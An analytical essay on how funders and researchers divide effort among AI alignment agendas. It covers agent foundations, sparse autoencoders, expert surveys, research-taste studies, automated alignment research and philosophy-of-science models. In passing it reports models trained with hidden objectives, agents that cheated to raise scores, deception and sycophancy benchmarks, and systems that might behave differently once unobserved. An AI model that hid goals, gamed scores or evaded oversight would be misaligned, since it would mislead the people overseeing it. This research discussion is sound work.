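MIRI's researchers took almost the opposite approach. In their agenda, called agent foundations, they looked for a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, because they believed nobody could safely build a very capable system without understanding such systems in general. They asked, for example, how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. Probability theory normally assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does.

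In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats a probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They showed how to set prices so that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Such prices behave sensibly. For example, if a distant digit of π looks random to every efficient method, the price of a bet that it is a 7 settles near 10 cents until someone calculates it.

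In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) had outside experts review earlier papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gave MIRI $500,000 that year but said it had strong reservations about the research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because one machine learning researcher, whom its advisers rated highly, had written a positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction.

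In December 2020 MIRI reported that its main research push, a set of mostly secret projects started in 2017, had largely failed. Its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in those projects to make them the institute's main effort. Because MIRI didn't publish the work, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were unsound or only too hard for a small team. The projects were separate from agent foundations, though people often take the announcement as a verdict on that research. Garrabrant's work on agent foundations continued, but in 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, and the agent foundations team left.

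Nobody has refuted the agent foundations agenda or used it to make an AI system safer. Without a test, people judge it by their broader views about strategy. Ngo is now excited about it because he thinks a theory of agents could help align the neural network systems that companies build anyway. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both implicitly saw such a theory mainly as a way to build a safe system from scratch. His argument for pursuing the agenda is reasonable, but it rests on a new use for the theory rather than a new result.

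### Sparse autoencoders

Within about a year and a half, researchers went from excitement to disappointment over sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading the internal activity of a neural network. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept may correspond to a pattern of activity across many units, called a direction.

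The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of candidate directions, called features. For each piece of text it tries to rebuild the model's activity from as few features as possible. Training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the features used)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise using many features at once. Suppose the activity has only two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features, which point in directions 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out. Activity of one unit along the first direction could therefore be the first feature at strength 1, or the first at strength 2 plus the others at strength 1 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the simple description and 4 in the other, so training picks the simple one.

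In October 2023 Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a very small language model and split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters could make sense of about 70% of them. In May 2024 the company found millions of features in a commercial model. When its researchers amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to produce text claiming that it was the bridge. Google DeepMind published hundreds of trained autoencoders for other researchers to use.

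DeepMind's interpretability team then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. It compared them with a linear probe, a much older method that learns one weight for each unit and adds up the weighted activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of harmful request missing from its training examples. Detectors that used a few autoencoder features could match the training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Two months earlier, a Stanford group had reported that simple methods also beat them at steering a model's behaviour.

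The harmful-request test was hard for autoencoders because the probe's makers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic tested something like this in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and some of their members used sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is weak evidence for autoencoders, since the successful teams also had the model's training data, but it fits DeepMind's view that they were still worth using for exploration.

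Some opinions of the wider field have also cooled. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who took risks on ambitious projects that had not worked out. In the discussion that followed, Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks was probably bad for AI safety overall, because the people who did it could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse. Even if they agreed about every result, the two could still disagree about this, because Shlegeris's claim depends on what those researchers would otherwise have achieved.

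Sparse autoencoders got a clear test much sooner than agent foundations because their results could be compared with those of a simpler method. DeepMind's comparison needed only a set of labelled requests and a probe, and no similar comparison exists for a theory of agents.

### Fifty-three specialists and 105 research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists between December 2024 and early March 2025 to rate the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise"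 score.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Specialists chose which fields to rate based on their expertise, so each of the 105 areas received about five ratings on average, mostly from people who had chosen that field. The ranking leaves out 29 areas, including all those on fairness, privacy and ethics, because too few people rated them.

The specialists agreed most about areas where someone can check a result soon, such as evaluating and monitoring AI systems. The variance in the table measures how much their ratings differed, averaged over the two questions.

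| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Datacentre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 2.21 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |

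The survey closed a few weeks before DeepMind announced its change of priorities. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the area that includes sparse autoencoders. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit the published average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Neither includes a neutral 3, so the average of 3.43 reflects divided opinion. The disagreement was not about interpretability as a whole, because specialists largely agreed that it was important to test whether interpretability methods work.

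The other two agendas ranked low. Embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about and is central to agent foundations, came 59th of the 76 ranked areas. Learning from AI feedback, a variant of learning from human feedback in which an AI system does the judging, came 69th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage. A specialist could think agent foundations essential and still doubt that $10 million would bring measurable progress in two years.

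The exact order is unreliable because few people rated the areas. The top area, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, had a perfect importance score from only three people. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as a rough guide. The broad preference for evaluation over theory is more trustworthy because it appears across many areas, although the survey can't show whether that preference is wise.

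### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Funders and research leaders usually have to choose between specific projects, not broad areas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experienced researchers agree on such choices and whether AI models can predict them. The study tested research taste, the skill of telling in advance which problems and approaches will prove fruitful.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship in AI safety. An AI model worked out questions that might have prompted each one, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, making 135. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence, then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their scores. The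 schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score a proposal alone and four to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had held their own discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which was lower than one might expect even from the modest agreement among grant reviewers. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements in which researchers said they were strongly confident.

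According to Baig and colleagues, agreement across all judgements was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. The gain came entirely from the confident judgements, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around their 68% agreement rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same people and proposals appear in multiple comparisons.

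Recordings of the discussions help explain this. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But ten minutes on a proposal can't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

### Why filtering raises agreement

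For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

Filtering removed the close calls, where a small difference in taste or a careless reading is enough to change the answer. The remaining pairs are easier to agree on, but that doesn't make the agreed answers correct. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

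agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Every level of agreement above 50% then fits two values of p.

| Judgements | Agreement | Chance that each researcher is right |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% or 38% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% or 20% |
| The 92 filtered pairs | 77% | 87% or 13% |

Researchers who are right 87% of the time agree as often as researchers who are right 13% of the time. The higher figure is more plausible, but that is an assumption about researchers rather than a finding. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. The ten came from two organisations, and people who have learned the same habits may favour the same kind of proposal whether or not it proves useful. If they share mistakes, 77% agreement is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 88%. To narrow that range, someone would have to carry out both proposals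 in many pairs and compare the results.

Baig and colleagues then asked 19 AI models to choose between the proposals in the same 92 pairs. The models matched the researchers between about 41% and 60% of the time. Only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance, and the margin was narrow. If all 19 had been guessing independently, at least one would have done that well more than a third of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more computation, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

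The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers were told not to focus on. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. It matched them on 60% of all pairs, which implies only about four matches among the 18 pairs from the same question. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models worked alone.

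Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. TASTE measures whether a model picks the same proposals as researchers, and nobody has yet checked the researchers' choices against results. A model that reliably picked the proposals researchers rejected could be a better judge than they are, so even a score well below chance would not prove bad judgement.

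### Beating experts where there is a score

AI systems have done much better at alignment research when they could measure their own progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again, and outperformed human researchers.

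In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader version of this experiment. Its agents worked on ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure had a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tests. The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Those checks matter because an agent can raise a score by exploiting quirks of one test.

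Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but the agents' best methods beat theirs. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with didn't improve the agents' results.

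The result suggests that expert taste adds little when an agent can quickly try an idea, see the score and try another. Good judgement saves wasted attempts, which matters less when each attempt takes little effort. The result is not evidence that the researchers would lose if they had months, because they had only eight hours and were compared against the best methods the agents found after many attempts.

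The experiment covers only failures that researchers already know about and can test for. The robot hand in 2017 also scored well on the measure its trainers used. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers who ran similar projects at Arcadia Impact report that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly and often misunderstood the score's purpose. Each run also produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of changes, which often misled the researchers who looked through them.

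Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no score, such as whether a more capable system would behave well once it could avoid detection. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. They describe the purpose of such research as producing an overall estimate of how safe the next system is. Agents can improve each measurable part of the evidence, but someone still has to judge what the evidence shows as a whole, and no benchmark can check that judgment before the system's release.

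## Dividing effort among rival alignment agendas

Funders of alignment research have to divide people and money among agendas before any benchmark can show which one is right. They rely on expert opinions that nobody has been able to check. Philosophers of science have studied this problem for several decades, mostly with simple mathematical models.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance. The story ends with the chemists "still working on the problem" because each of them reasonably chose X-rays and nobody tried building models, which would have worked.

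### Ten researchers and two approaches

In an invented example, there is a 0.6 chance that only approach A works, a 0.3 chance that only approach B works, and a 0.1 chance that neither does. Each researcher on a workable approach has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem, so the chance that at least one of n researchers on that approach solves it is 1 − 0.7^n.

If all ten researchers work on A, the group succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 58%. With six on A and four on B, the probability is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^6) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^4), or 76%, and no other split does better. The first researcher on B adds nine percentage points, while the tenth on A adds less than one, because the other nine will almost certainly solve the problem if A works at all.

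The last column of the table covers the case in which the field has ranked the two approaches in the wrong order and B actually has the 0.6 chance.

| On A | On B | Success if the field's estimates are right | Success if A and B are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% | 29% |
| 8 | 2 | 72% | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 76% | 72% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% |

Experts should divide the work even if they are exactly right about the odds. If they might be wrong, dividing it also protects against their error, since an even split gives up only one point and does not require them to rank the approaches correctly.

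Kitcher gives a general formula for cases like this. If there are N researchers, the two methods have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being workable, and each method's chance of success grows with the number of people on it as p(1 − e^(−kn)), the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here k measures how much difference each researcher makes. In the example k is 0.357, and the formula gives 5.97.

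Dividing the work isn't always best. All ten should work on A if A is more than about 25 times as likely as B to be workable. Two researchers should also work together, and only a third should go to B. Kitcher also considers methods that yield little until enough people work on them. If each method needs the whole community to reach its full potential, everyone should join the better one. A funder who spreads ten people over ten agendas may therefore get less than one who splits them between two.

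### Why anyone would choose the less promising approach

A researcher who wants only to be right has no obvious reason to work on the less promising of two approaches. Kitcher says this choice begins to look rational only when we consider the researcher as a member of a community. He thinks a few stubborn geologists served their community well in the 1920s and 1930s by developing the theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

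Kitcher thinks ambition can lead researchers to spread themselves across approaches, even without altruism. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it, an approach becomes less attractive as more people join it. The ten researchers in the example would settle at eight on A and two on B, where each person on A has a 7.1% chance of the prize, each person on B has a 7.7% chance, and nobody gains by switching. The group would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone chose the likelier approach.

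Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related case for giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This rule is hard on a team that finishes a week later, but a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit. Strevens argues that in such cases rewarding the first discoverer spreads effort efficiently among research programmes.

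Real rewards are less lopsided than this. Stein (2021) studied structural biologists whose rivals beat them to a result, and found that their papers received only 20% fewer citations and their careers suffered modestly. This weakens Kitcher's mechanism. If a runner-up keeps 80% of the credit, a researcher on A can expect at least 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 units of credit, however crowded A becomes. A lone researcher on B can expect 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. All ten would choose A, and the group's chance of success would return to 58%.

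Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, raises the more serious objection that journals give credit for a result before anyone has repeated it. A large project that repeated published psychology experiments reproduced the original result in only about 39% of cases. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11%, and other researchers had cited the failures about as often as the successes. Kitcher's model assumes that anyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Where people can't, ambitious researchers will favor whatever produces impressive answers quickly. An alignment researcher can become well known for a method years before anyone learns whether it works on more capable systems.

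The models also assume that researchers can judge how likely each approach is to succeed and how many people are working on it, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, arguing that small changes to their assumptions undercut the conclusions. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, point out that such models give every scientist the same standards, whereas real scientists often have different and equally legitimate ones. The researchers who judged alignment proposals for TASTE disagreed partly because their standards differed in this way. The formula's exact answer is therefore of little use to a funder, but the reason for dividing the work doesn't depend on those details, since it is only that each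 extra person on a popular approach adds less.

### Agreeing too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated a community whose opinions change as results come in. In his simulation, doctors can prescribe an old drug, which they know works half the time, or a new one with an unknown success rate. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. The new drug is slightly better, with a success rate of 50.1%. But if a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to drop it, nobody collects more evidence about it and the mistake becomes permanent.

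In simulations published in 2007 and 2010, Zollman found that groups in which everyone talked to everyone reached agreement sooner, but were more often wrong, than groups in which each member talked to only two others. His historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, but he used a stain that shows the ulcer bacterium poorly. On Zollman's account, this influential study led researchers to drop the bacterial theory for decades. Later research suggests that they had mostly dropped it before Palmer published, so the episode may not be an example of too much communication leading researchers to the wrong conclusion.

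For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. They found that less communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the options. A doctor would need about a million patients to tell a 50.1% success rate from 50% with reasonable confidence, but only about 400 to tell 55% from 50%. When the difference was easier to detect, less communication only slowed the researchers down.

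Alignment has few researchers, and its results are hard to interpret, so it may be one of the difficult cases where less communication can help. That is still a poor reason for alignment researchers to stop talking to one another. The harm in Zollman's model occurs because nobody keeps testing the unpopular option, and a funder can pay someone to do that while everyone shares their results. In another set of simulations, Wu found that groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members all copied the best one, because they tried more solutions before settling.

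### From past mistakes to neglected agendas

People often use the history of rejected ideas to argue for unpopular alignment research. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Experts have dismissed or neglected ideas that later proved transformative.
2. Experts' low opinion of an alignment agenda is therefore weak evidence against it.
3. Some neglected agendas are therefore probably sound.
4. Funders should therefore move people and money to neglected agendas.

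AE Studio, a software consultancy that spends some of its profits on alignment research, has best stated the case for pursuing neglected approaches. In December 2023 it listed ten approaches that it considered neglected, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and using brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. About 15 full-time staff work on alignment there, according to Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*.

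Experts have dismissed great ideas. Whether their low opinion is weak evidence also depends on how many bad ideas they dismiss. Researchers have checked the judgments of some journals and grant panels, which on average did better than chance.

AE Studio's *Neglect* tries to show by calculation that dismissals are usually wrong. In its example, a critic who misjudges 2% of steps reviews a plan with 1,000 steps, of which 0.5% are faulty. The critic will flag about five faulty steps and about 20 sound ones, so more than 80% of the flagged steps are sound.

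The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that only one step in 200 is faulty. If one in ten is faulty, which seems more realistic for an untested research plan, 84% of the flagged steps are faulty. Even on AE Studio's numbers, a plan with 1,000 steps has only a 0.7% chance of containing no faulty step, so a critic who rejects the whole plan will nearly always be right, though often for the wrong reason. The calculation better supports asking a second critic, because if they independently flag the same step, the chance that it is faulty rises from 20% to 92%.

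For the claim that some neglected agendas are sound, AE Studio offers a simple model. If there are 100 neglected approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. AE Studio calls the model highly simplified, and three problems with it matter a good deal:

- The 1% is a guess. At 0.1% each, the chance falls to about 10%.
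- The approaches are unlikely to be independent. Several of those on AE Studio's list borrow from neuroscience, and they could all fail because neural networks turn out to differ too much from brains.
- A sound approach helps only if someone picks it and makes it work. A team that can try ten of the 100 has about a 10% chance of including a crucial one.

Even if some neglected agendas are sound, moving people to them weakens the agendas they leave. With six researchers on A and four on B, taking one away from A lowers the chance of success by three percentage points. Putting that person on a third approach with a 1% chance of being workable raises it by only 0.3 points, so the third approach would need roughly a 10% chance to justify the move. In a field of 30 researchers, though, the extra people on A and B add so little that it is worth assigning someone to an approach with a 1% chance.

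The argument for funding neglected alignment agendas depends much more on how crowded the popular ones are than on examples from the history of science, such as Katalin Karikó. AE Studio says that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas, which would be a good reason to fund unpopular work, but it gives no figures.

AE Studio also cites researchers' own pessimism in its case for neglected approaches. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the respondents predicted their colleagues' views of the various agendas very accurately but didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. However, a field can be off track because its problem is hard, and people who predict their colleagues' opinions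 well aren't necessarily good at judging agendas.

*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a critical reply to AE Studio's list, says that funders should consider whether an agenda's success might make things worse, not only whether others have overlooked it. In the discussion under AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, the company's side answers that others are already pushing AI capabilities so hard that its own accidental contribution would be negligible. That is a fair answer for small amounts of research, but less convincing for a method that succeeds. AE Studio now says that the alignment methods likely to last are those that also make models more capable, so any success would speed up AI by design.

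In the same discussion, a reader proposed a neglected idea of his own, a new kind of language model. AE Studio's side doubted that it would apply to future systems and remarked that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason". The reply was sensible, but it is awkward for the general argument because it shows that AE Studio doesn't treat neglect alone as a reason for support either. It looks for ideas that are both neglected and plausible, and most of the effort goes into judging which ones are plausible.

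Soares of MIRI argues for neglected work without relying on historical examples. He thinks an AI system's abilities may suddenly begin to apply much more broadly while its good behaviour doesn't, and he goes through current research proposals to explain why he thinks they miss this problem. He may be wrong about the danger, but critics can dispute his reasoning, whereas the claim that an agenda resembles early messenger RNA research gives them little to dispute.

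### Pursuing an agenda and relying on it

Researchers can reasonably pursue many agendas that developers can't safely rely on. *Rationally warranted promise* compares choosing what to pursue with a health service's choice of which treatments to pay for, which weighs expected costs against expected benefits. By the same weighing, relying on a method that brings a gain G when it works and a loss L when it fails makes sense only if the chance that it works is above L / (L + G). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the method has to be more than 99% likely to work. Approach A, which has a 60% chance of working, is well worth six researchers' time but is nowhere near reliable enough to build a dangerous system on.

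Dividing the work also makes false solutions more likely. If each researcher on an unworkable approach has a 10% chance of producing an answer that looks right but isn't, the chance of at least one such answer is 26% with all ten researchers on A and 41% with six on A and four on B. The split raises the chance of a real solution from 58% to 76%, but developers also have to be better at telling real solutions from false ones. Medicine uses randomised trials for this, but no trial can yet show whether an alignment method will work on a system more capable than any that exists.

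Karikó and Weissman published their key paper in 2005, and a vaccine followed in 2020. If there is a deadline, a sound alignment agenda that takes 15 years to win recognition may come too late to be useful, so a funder who wants to guard against misjudgement has to support rival agendas early. But a short deadline also reduces what a small group can gain by splitting up. If the 30% in the example is a researcher's chance over ten years and the group has only two years, each researcher's chance falls to about 7%, and putting all ten on A becomes slightly better than dividing them. Kitcher similarly concludes that dividing work between rival theories is less attractive when there is a lot to gain by acting immediately.

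Few funders support alignment research, and people in a small community tend to make the same mistakes. If five funders each had an independent 70% chance of dismissing a sound agenda, all five would dismiss it about 17% of the time. If they all relied on the same advisers, that chance would be close to 70%. Adding funders therefore makes this less likely only if they form their own opinions.

### When to trust research taste

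Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts such as fire commanders, whose quick intuitions are often right. In a 2009 paper they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. Both thought intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't, however confident they feel.

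Some alignment work meets these conditions fairly well. A researcher who tries to make a model less sycophantic finds out within days whether a change helped, and can develop a good sense of what tends to work. The ten failures that Anthropic's agents worked on, which include obeying prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, all allow similarly quick feedback. But the agents' success suggests that researchers need taste less when feedback is quick, which is also when their taste is most reliable.

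No one has practice judging whether a method will control a system that can tell when people are watching it, because no one has seen how such an attempt turns out. Twenty years in the field may help a researcher notice a bad argument, but they don't provide that practice.

Researchers could write down probabilities for next month's experiments and score them afterwards. This would give them feedback they now mostly lack and give funders a record of their accuracy. The record would be good evidence of skill at choosing experiments, but weaker evidence of skill at choosing agendas. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their views of long-run risks.

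Selection tests for research taste have had modest success so far. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people in each intake with AI safety mentors, asked some applicants for summer 2026 to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' scores with whether a mentor later put them on a ranked list. When one ranked and one unranked applicant were paired, the ranked applicant had the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the top score band and 12% of those in the bottom band.

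A separate score based on applicants' research record and technical skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so combining them should predict better than either alone, perhaps at around 68% if both follow bell curves.

None of this shows that the test measures taste. The outcome was a mentor's opinion, which nobody has yet checked against the fellows' later research. Mentors also seem to have seen the scores, since MATS reports that they "looked past the score" of applicants who had misused AI tools. If they considered everyone else's scores, the test partly predicted its own effect on their opinions. Applicants also chose whether to take the test, and those who did were stronger on average.

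### Ways to fund disputed work

Funders have several ways to support work that their reviewers disagree about, and they correct different errors.

Under a partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest. The evidence for this approach is reasonably good, though indirect. In a study by Pier and colleagues, mock panels that reviewed the same grant applications agreed with one another no better than chance, and NIH grants with similar scores did about equally well, so a lottery among decent proposals loses little information. A funder could also learn how much difference the money made by comparing projects that won the draw with those that lost. But a lottery can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, because an agenda they all think is hopeless never gets into the draw.

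Another option is to let one reviewer fund a proposal over the objections of the others. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 20% chance of championing a bold, sound proposal and a 5% chance of championing a bad one. At least one will then champion the sound proposal 59% of the time and the bad one 19% of the time. This rule would fund far more sound proposals than a vote would, but also more bad ones, so a funder would have to limit each reviewer to, say, one choice a year.

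Two findings from ordinary grant and journal review fit this idea. NIH staff who made exceptions for about 1% of grants picked projects that did better than their scores predicted, and journal editors who overruled lukewarm referees often favoured novel work. Neither finding tested the rule. The rule also needs reviewers who think differently, since four people with the same training may include no champion.

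A funder can instead reserve a fixed share of its budget for disputed agendas. In the worked example, moving two of the ten researchers to B achieves about three-quarters of the gain from the best split. The support for this approach comes mostly from models like Kitcher's, which also suggest how it could fail. If an agenda needs a critical mass, one researcher switching to it achieves nothing, so Kitcher sees some advantage in laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. A reserved share should therefore fund one or two full teams before it funds ten lone researchers.

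Funders also need to define "disputed", or the money will go to anything unpopular. O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggests defining it by how much specialists' ratings differ. An area that splits opinion, as feature and circuit analysis did, can have the same average rating as one that everyone rates 3, but only the area that splits opinion has informed people who think the others are making a mistake.

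Finally, a funder can pay for a small test of many ideas and fix in advance what result will end each project. If five of 100 ideas are sound and a full trial of each idea costs 20 units, trying them all costs 2,000 units, or 400 for each sound idea. Suppose a preliminary test costs one unit per idea and passes 80% of the sound ideas and 10% of the others. About 13.5 ideas then go on to a full trial, four of them sound, and the total cost falls to 370 units, or about 93 for each sound idea that passes.

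*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that researchers may take more risks when reviewers judge results instead of plans. A small grant lets someone with an odd hunch produce a result without first persuading a panel that the hunch is right.

Small tests can mislead because they evaluate only the first version of an idea. A test of the perceptron in 1965 or of synthetic messenger RNA in 1995 would have ended either project, and the results would have justified stopping. A stopping rule should therefore specify both the defect that ended the work and the evidence that would justify restarting it. For messenger RNA, that evidence might have been any sign that a modified molecule caused less inflammation.

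Such a rule is easy to set for a tool like the sparse autoencoder, because a funder can ask whether it beats a simple probe by a certain date. It is much harder to set for agent foundations. In the short run, a funder could at most ask for a prediction about a real neural network that researchers didn't already expect, and a good theory might take longer than any grant to produce one.
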